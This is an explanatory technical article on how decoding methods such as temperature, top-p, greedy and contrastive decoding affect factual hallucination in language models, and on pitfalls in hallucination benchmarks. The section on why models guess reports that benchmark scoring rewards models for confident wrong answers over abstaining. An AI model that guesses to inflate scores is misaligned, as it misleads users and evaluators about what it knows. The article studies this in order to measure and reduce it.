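# How Changes to Decoding Affect Factual Hallucination in Language Models

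## How a language model produces text, and what counts as hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Decoding is the procedure for choosing each piece. Training, which is expensive, sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Whoever runs the model can change the decoding without changing the weights. Researchers have proposed many such changes, some to make models faster and some to reduce factual hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or have no support in the information available to the model. A change's effect on the hallucination rate depends on where in the computation it acts and on what caused the hallucinations.

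### From text to the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models compute the next token with a transformer, a network design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the transformer's steps in detail.

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which supplies a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. An attention block gathers information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "capital" and "Australia". A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its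 output to what is already there:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position, which puts it on a standard scale, and multiplies it by the output map, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

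p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Sydney" has a logit of 5, "Canberra" 4 and "Melbourne" 2, that each is a single token, and that nothing else scores high enough to matter. Softmax gives them about 71%, 26% and 4%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will answer Sydney every time. A random draw from the same probabilities will give the right answer about once in four.

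Because each layer adds its output to the same running vector, the vector after layer 20 has the same shape as the vector after the last layer, so the output map can also turn it into a full set of logits. Researchers call this the logit lens. It is less clear how much these intermediate logits mean. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each layer as preserving and refining what came before, but Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information that earlier layers added. A token could therefore have the highest logit at a middle layer but not at the last one, and the later layers might have corrected a mistake or introduced one.

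### Where a decoding modification can act

The most familiar modifications change the final probabilities. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises Sydney's probability from 71% to 88%. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so if the top token is wrong, a low temperature makes it more likely to be chosen, while a high one gives the other tokens a greater chance. Other sampling settings discard the least probable tokens before the draw.

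A modification can also change which layer the output map reads. In early exit, the software takes the token from an intermediate layer without running the later ones, which saves computation. Layer skipping drops some layers from the stack, so the output map receives a sum without those layers' terms.

The remaining option is to compare two predictions. Contrastive decoding scores each token by how much more likely it is under a stronger prediction than under a weaker one. If the weaker prediction also favours Sydney, perhaps because people write about Sydney more often, the subtraction removes part of Sydney's lead, and Canberra may then score higher. The weaker prediction can come from a smaller model, from the same model without some of its context, or from an earlier layer of the same model. Unlike changing the temperature, comparing predictions, reading another layer and skipping layers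 can all change which token ranks first, but the new top token isn't necessarily correct.

### Three failures under one name

Researchers define hallucination differently. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which output is hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

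One kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." An evaluator needs an outside reference to catch it.

Another kind of error is unsupported content, a statement that may well be true but that the documents given to the model do not back up. Bang and colleagues describe a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model replies Paris. The games did take place in Paris, but the answer misreports the document, which is the error that matters if the user wants a faithful summary of a contract or a patient's notes.

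A model can also invent an entity or citation. In another of their examples, a model asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, praises its unique collections of novels. When writing code, models sometimes invent software packages. A model asked about something that does not exist should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying the thing is not known. The fabrication rate is the share of questions about things that do not exist, or are not in the documents, that receive a made-up answer.

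A citation can also be wrong when the source exists but does not support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks these two things separately. In one of its examples, a response cites a real paper on the question set SimpleQA for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A tool that checks only whether the reference exists would accept the claim.

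Outdated answers usually get their own category. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues class this as a failure of factuality, not as hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. The remedy also differs, since a model that abstains avoids inventing an answer but still lacks the missing fact, which a current document can supply. Fan and colleagues also set aside stale data, along with retrieval errors, in which a search step fetches the wrong document, and reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, arguing that these reflect different capabilities. A decoding change that made a model more faithful to its training data would not alter the Tokyo answer, so an evaluator who counted that answer as a hallucination would understate the effect of the change.

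However, hallucinations are not always clearly distinct from reasoning errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify a model's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as a hallucination, though others would call it a reasoning error.

### Two causes of a false answer

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact, or it may hold some evidence for the right answer and still select another token. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each model every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the fact as missing. If it appeared all six times, they classed the fact as held and asked the question again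 with altered prompts.

The models then got between 4% and 24% of the held facts wrong. Error rates were highest when the prompt already contained wrong answers to other questions, but the models made errors even when instructed to be entirely factual and precise. With that instruction, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Adding a further request for factual answers before the prompt corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on held facts, depending on model and setting, but at most about 3% of the errors on missing facts.

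Larger models seem to lack fewer facts, but they still often fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Part of this difference arises because the test for recall is stricter. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the share of encoded facts is probably lower for obscure material.

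The distinction matters because it determines how much a change to decoding can help. If the training data held no trace of someone's birthday, no rule for choosing tokens will find it, and the best result is for the model to abstain. If the model holds evidence for the right date but scores another date slightly higher, a different way of reading or comparing the scores might put the right date first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports errors of this kind, in which the correct token can be read from intermediate layers but the model outputs a different one.

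It is still a hypothesis that a decoding modification can exploit such evidence. Simhi and colleagues recovered answers by changing the prompt, and Calderon and colleagues did so by letting the model think. Neither result shows that changing only how the software treats the scores would recover the same answers. If a modification works by recovering facts the model holds, it should correct many errors on those facts and very few on facts it lacks. If it appears to help equally with both, the apparent improvement has another cause.

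### Why models guess

The best-known explanation for why a model answers even when it lacks a fact is statistical. Kalai and colleagues first set it out in a preprint of September 4, 2025, and published a revised version in *Nature* on April 22, 2026.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it never saw. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many never appeared. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong,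 even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Later training could teach the model to abstain. The second half of the argument is that it often does not, because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favor models that guess. If an error lost one point instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 50%.

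The bound on errors applies only to text sampled from a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true. Greedy and contrastive decoding deliberately depart from those probabilities, so the bound sets no fixed limit on what decoding can achieve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

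### Snowballing

One wrong token can lead a model to produce more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. But when the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

GPT-4 began over 95% of its answers to questions of this type with "Yes" or "No". It therefore committed to an answer after a single pass through its layers, although the problem needs many steps of calculation. In decoding, every later token depends on the tokens already chosen, and the most plausible continuation of "No" is a factorisation. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for an early error that leads the model to write further errors consistent with it. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised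 67% of its own false supporting claims when the claims were presented separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the errors sharply, although an error in the reasoning could still lead to further errors.

More recently, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers by open models and compared how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often it was unsupported after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The title is stronger than these figures justify. The rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew, which implies that the rate after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. Larger models therefore made fewer errors in both cases,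 although their errors were more clustered.

Errors within one answer are therefore not independent. A decoding change that alters a single early token can prevent or cause a series of false claims, so the number of false claims in an answer may be a poor measure of how many token choices went wrong.

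## How hallucination is measured when the decoding method changes

Changing the decoding method can affect whether a model's statements are true, but it can also make answers longer or shorter, more repetitive, or more likely to end in "I don't know". Every common measure of hallucination is affected by at least one of these side effects, so the same decoder can score better on one benchmark and worse on another.

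### Scoring answers that someone else wrote

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite a common misconception, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. Software feeds it each reference answer and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, which gives a probability for the whole answer. Researchers then report up to three scores:

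- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is more probable than every false one.
- MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total probability of all the reference answers, averaged over questions.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that are more probable than every false one, averaged over questions.

MC1, MC2 and MC3 can move in different directions when the decoder changes. Suppose a question has two true answers, with relative probabilities of 20 and 5, and two false ones, with 15 and 10. The model scores 100% on MC1, 50% on MC2 (25 out of 50) and 50% on MC3. A new decoder changes the probabilities to 14 and 14 for the true answers and 15 and 7 for the false ones. MC1 and MC3 drop to zero, while MC2 rises to 56% (28 out of 50).

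*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a method that subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's. On one model, MC1 fell by about a point while MC2 rose by about thirteen. The paper describes MC1 as a "winner takes all" metric that is more sensitive to fluctuations. That is fair, but MC1 is also closer to greedy decoding, since only the top-ranked option counts. MC2 depends on the size of the gaps between probabilities, which contrastive methods change by design. If a modification flattened the probabilities until all the reference answers were equally likely, MC2 would equal the share of reference answers that are true, whatever the model had learned. A large gain on MC2 with little or no gain on MC1 is therefore weak evidence that the model would write fewer false answers.

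FACTOR applies the same idea to longer text. The model receives the start of a passage from Wikipedia or a news article, then assigns probabilities to the true continuation and to three versions that each contain an error. The score is the share of passages for which the true continuation gets the highest probability.

Both tests take little compute and need no judge, but the model generates no text in either. It has no chance to abstain, run on too long or build on its own earlier mistake, so the tests cannot measure a decoder's effect on snowballing. The decoder under test may also differ slightly from the one a user would run. DoLa's plausibility constraint discards tokens to which the final layer assigns too low a probability, by giving them a score of minus infinity. One such token in a reference answer would make the whole answer's probability zero. Chuang and colleagues therefore replaced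 minus infinity with −1000 for these two benchmarks, and left out the repetition penalty that they use when the model generates text. Any sampling setting that discards tokens would raise the same problem.

### Judging short answers the model writes

TruthfulQA also has an open-ended version, in which the model writes its own answer and a fine-tuned GPT-3 scores it for truth and informativeness. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a decoding method can raise the truth score by making the model refuse more often.

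Chuang and colleagues report refusals separately, and their figures show how large this effect can be. As a comparison for DoLa, they ran ordinary contrastive decoding on a 33-billion-parameter model, using a 7-billion-parameter model for the weaker prediction. The share of true answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, while the share of refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7%.

The usual remedy is to combine truth and informativeness into one score, "truth times info". Multiplying the two marks for each answer and then averaging gives the share of answers that are both true and informative. Multiplying the two averages instead gives the same result only if truth and informativeness are independent, but refusals make them strongly dependent.

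The table in *DoLa* seems to mix the two calculations. For contrastive decoding on the 33-billion-parameter model, the combined score of 36.7% is exactly the product of the averages for truth (81.5%) and informativeness (45.0%). For the unmodified model, the averages are 62.5% and 69.0%, and their product is 43.1%, but the table gives 31.7%. That is almost the lowest share of true and informative answers those averages allow, which means that nearly every uninformative answer counted as true. If that also happened under contrastive decoding, only about 26.5% of its answers were both true and informative. Contrastive decoding would then have made this model about five points worse, whereas the table shows it five points better.

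A simpler measure is accuracy on short factual questions with one indisputable answer, as in the question set SimpleQA:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way, so it cannot show whether a decoder replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Some question sets have also become too easy. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong. A better decoder could hardly raise that score. SimpleQA remains useful for models without search.

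### Rates that count abstention

An evaluator needs at least three counts to separate errors from abstentions: correct, wrong and abstained. Different ways of turning these counts into a rate can rank decoders differently.

One widely reported rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that covers business, the humanities, science, health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

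hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula does not include correct answers. The rate describes how often the model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, so it measures the model's tendency to guess rather than the chance that a given answer is false. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which runs from −100 to 100.

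Take three decoders and 100 questions, with invented results and no partly correct answers:

| | Decoder A | Decoder B | Decoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong, per question asked | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Wrong, per question answered | 33% | 17% | 29% |
| Wrong, among answers not correct | 75% | 20% | 93% |
| Net score | 30 | 40 | 42 |

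B has the lowest error rate on every measure, but the order of A and C depends on the measure. C gives ten more correct answers than A and two fewer wrong ones, but its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 93%, compared with 75% for A. C's rate is higher because only 30 of its responses are not correct, and almost all of those are wrong answers rather than abstentions.

This matters a good deal for modifications meant to recover facts that a model already holds. Suppose a modification turned all ten of A's abstentions into correct answers and changed nothing else. No answer would be worse, but the hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 100%, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would reject the modification.

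The choice between B and C depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, C is slightly better, as the net score shows. If the harm is more than about 1.1 times the good, B is better. The harm is surely greater than that in most medical or legal uses, so the net score's one-for-one penalty is probably too lenient there.

The latest published scores show the same reversal between real models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which imply about 65% correct and 17% wrong. Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which imply about 12% wrong and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Fable 5.2 therefore seems less likely than Opus 5.5 to abstain when it lacks the answer,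 but it gives fewer wrong answers overall.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, among answers not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% in October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports rates of 59% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so its higher rate doesn't show that it gives more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra did.

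A low hallucination rate doesn't imply knowledge either, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. On the leaderboard for the previous question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The kind of question also affects how often models abstain. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure, using the same templates for both. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. They guess that the training data contains just enough about an obscure item to make an answer seem possible, but nothing about an invented one. A fabrication rate measured only on invented items could therefore understate how often a decoder hallucinates on obscure real topics.

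### Checking long text claim by claim

A biography or a legal memo contains dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text loses most of the information. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits the text into atomic facts, meaning short statements that each make one claim, and reports the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

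SAFE, which was introduced with the benchmark LongFact, replaces the fixed source with web search. A model extracts the claims and writes up to five search queries for each, reading the results of one query before writing the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the snippets on the search page. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous snippet can lead it to accept a false one. LongFact has also become easy, with hallucination rates around 1% for the GPT-5 family even without search.

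Precision favors cautious output in a different way from the truth score. A decoder that produces three safe sentences can score higher than one that produces thirty informative ones. To offset this, researchers often also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the text includes.

HalluHard is a harder test of the same general kind. It has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside coding instructs the model to cite a source for each factual claim. The judge, a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini, then works through these steps:

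1. It extracts claims that have both a citation and some content to check.
2. It searches for each claim, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

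The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain. For coding questions, the judge reads the whole response and counts it as hallucinated if any installation command, import or function call refers to something that does not exist.

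The rates are high, though the models date from late 2025:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

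The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, averaged 85.1%. Most failures concerned content. With web search, Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or missing source for only 7.0% of research claims, but for 29.5% the source did not support the claim. In the citation domains, hallucination also tended to increase over the three turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, which looks like snowballing.

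The average in the last column is hard to interpret because it combines a rate per claim in three domains with a rate per response in the fourth, coding. A coding response with twenty function calls has more chances to fail than one with two, so a decoder that shortens code could lower the coding rate without making any single call more reliable.

Length affects the other domains too. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps models comparable even when some write less. Sampling gives each response a similar weight, but a model that writes only a few safe claims will still have a low rate. The sample also doesn't show how many false claims the full answer contains. An answer with 40 claims and a 20% rate has eight false claims, while one with 10 claims and a 30% rate has three. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5 had a similar rate with high reasoning effort (44.8%)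 and low (46.2%), but it cited 1,073 distinct sources with high effort and 734 with low. A reader of the longer answers probably saw more false claims in total.

For anyone interested in decoding, the most relevant result is a single sentence: rates were largely stable across temperature settings.

### Comparing two decoders fairly

Most published benchmark scores compare models, using decoding settings chosen by the evaluator or the developer. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at 0, unless the developer recommends something else. To measure the effect of decoding, an evaluator has to change only the decoder and keep the model and everything else the same.

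A fair comparison of decoding methods must use the same weights and the same software to run them. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of open models with the firm's own installations, and 24 of them scored lower by a statistically significant margin. Hosting companies compress the weights, cap the output length and sometimes introduce bugs, so running decoder A through one company and decoder B through another could produce a difference that has nothing to do with decoding. Reasoning effort must also match. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

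Both decoders also need the same prompts, including any instruction about when to abstain. This is harder in a multi-turn test such as HalluHard, where the simulated user responds to the model's last answer, so two decoders that give different first answers will get different second questions. An evaluator can write the follow-up questions in advance, or compare the decoders on the first turn only and treat the later turns as separate evidence.

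With identical prompts, the evaluator can compare the decoders question by question, which is much more sensitive than comparing two totals. Suppose decoder A gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and decoder B gets 270 wrong. If these results are treated as two unrelated samples, the difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily explain it. But suppose the decoders differ on only 70 questions, with B right on 50 and A right on 20. If there were no real difference, those 70 should split about evenly. A split of 50 to 20 is 3.6 standard errors from even, which is strong evidence that B makes fewer errors. This method, called McNemar's test, works for any yes-or-no verdict. For long answers, the evaluator should compare whole answers or conversations, since the claims inside one answer are not independent.

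Testing a decoder that draws tokens at random also requires several runs per question. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of runs on a long-document test from 10 to 25, the average 95% confidence interval shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. More runs alone should have brought it to about ±3.0, but the firm also corrected two answer keys and updated its grader. Repeated runs reduce only the noise from sampling. They can't make up for too few questions, and they add little for greedy decoding, which gives nearly the same answer each time.

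Most modifications have settings to tune, such as which layers to compare or how strongly to subtract. Tuning them on the test questions exaggerates the benefit. If 20 settings were equally good, and chance moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be almost 4 points too high. Chuang and colleagues limited this risk on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by considering only two to four groups of layers for DoLa to draw on, and by using two-fold validation, in which each half of the questions selects the setting for the other half. But both halves come from the same benchmark, so the result does not show that the chosen layers suit questions outside it. The baseline needs tuning too, because a carefully tuned modification may beat an untuned temperature only because of the tuning.

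Repetition penalties can also confound comparisons between decoders. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive logits by a constant. Chuang and colleagues set this constant to 1.2 because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, particularly in long reasoning. The penalty can change which facts the model states. If a biography has already used a surname whose logit is now 5, a penalty of 1.2 reduces that logit to about 4.2, and a different name with a logit of 4.5 will take its place. Evaluators should give both decoders the same penalty and ideally also test both without one.

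A comparison should report abstentions, truncated answers and length separately from errors. Rambling output may reach the length limit before it gives an answer, and a grader may then record "not attempted", which lowers the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate just as an abstention would. For short questions, the comparison should at least count correct, wrong, abstained and truncated answers separately. For long text, it should report the number of claims and the number of false claims per answer alongside the percentage.

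### Contamination and mistakes by the judge

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers were in the model's training data. Two decoders that share the same weights have the same exposure to that data, so contamination does not automatically favour one of them, but it can still distort the comparison. If the model has memorised an answer, any decoder will produce it, which hides a real difference between the decoders. A method that recovers partly memorised text may also do well on a contaminated benchmark and fail on new questions.

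Private questions are the main defence against leaked questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the AA-Omniscience dataset in October, it removed public questions and those that had become too easy, and rewrote ambiguous or mistaken ones, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. The firm also checked whether models did better on public questions than on private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions, which suggests that leaks had little effect on scores, at least on that benchmark.

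HalluHard takes almost the opposite approach to source material. It draws its research questions from papers published up to 2023, so that the models will probably have seen those papers. This is sensible, because testing whether a model misreports what it has learned requires material it could have learned. Only the question together with its answer has to stay out of the training data.

Errors by the judge are harder to remove. To check HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours annotating more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while SAFE agreed with it on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students also disagreed with each other on some claims, agreeing on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. Because the sample is small, the 87.9% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way,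 and more if errors within a response are related. All ten responses were about research papers, so the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims is less certain.

An imperfect judge usually makes the difference between two decoders' hallucination rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 20%, and the judge mislabels 12% of correct claims and 12% of hallucinated ones. The measured rates will be about 35% and 27%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to under 8, so the evaluator needs more claims to detect it.

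The judge's errors distort the comparison more if they depend on the decoder. One decoder may produce more specific claims, and the judge will mark true ones as false if it cannot find evidence that is deep inside a PDF. Another may produce vague claims that almost any source seems to support. More data will not correct this bias. To look for it, a person can check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each decoder, without knowing which decoder produced which text, and compare how often the judge marked true claims as false and false claims as true.

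## Temperature, top-p, greedy decoding and agreement between samples

The simplest decoding changes leave the model's logits alone and affect only how the software picks a token from them. People often reduce the randomness of this choice, hoping to get fewer false statements. This reduces false statements when the model's most probable answer is right and increases them when it is wrong. In recent tests, the average effect is usually small.

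### How the sampling settings work

At a temperature of T, the softmax formula becomes:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one, so temperature zero means greedy decoding. As T grows, the probabilities become more equal. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne from 71%, 26% and 4% to 55%, 33% and 12%.

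Top-k and top-p discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the kept set S so that they sum to one:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summing over the tokens u in S, and p′(v) = 0 for every token outside S

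With k = 2, top-k sampling drops Melbourne and leaves Sydney with 73% and Canberra with 27%. A top-p threshold of 0.9 has the same effect here, because Sydney and Canberra together have 96% of the original probability. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only Sydney, so the choice is the same as in greedy decoding. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and more when it is spread out.

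Temperature and top-p also interact. If the software applies a temperature of 2 before top-p, Sydney and Canberra together have only 88% of the probability, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps Melbourne as well.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding is never wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is wrong 40% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, greedy decoding is always wrong, and sampling is wrong 60% of the time.

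| Setting | Errors if the right answer has probability 0.6 | Errors if it has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 55% |

If a test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average error rate would be 50% in every row. A benchmark could therefore show no effect of temperature even though the setting changed the results on every question.

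Greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is right 60% of the time if it always picks the first. If it samples at temperature 1, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The difference shrinks as the model becomes more certain. When one answer has a probability of 0.99, sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding 99% of the time, whether that answer is true or false.

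The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to make such near-certainty more common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The base models each gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. The tuned versions each gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many, but they also gave more right answers at that confidence level. Temperature should therefore matter less for a tuned model than for its base version.

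### Temperature and made-up answers about documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI. The test software uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so every question has a known answer that no model could have memorised. All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also about 128,000 tokens, and 11 also about 200,000.

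Some questions ask for facts from one document or several. Others ask about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the error rate on this second group.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
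| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The median model had a fabrication rate of about 26% at 32,000 tokens, and every model's rate was at least 10% at 200,000 tokens. These figures slightly understate fabrication because they use each model's lowest rate across the temperatures and hardware tested.

The experiment used 172 billion tokens, but more than 99% were input, and the models wrote about 1.1 billion. The total mostly reflects the length of the documents, which the software fed in again for each question.

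Temperature made little difference to overall accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 72 points apart. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 405B, with a gap of 7.9 points. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The 2-point gap is between the best and worst temperatures, whatever they were, although Roig at one point describes it as the advantage of temperature zero.

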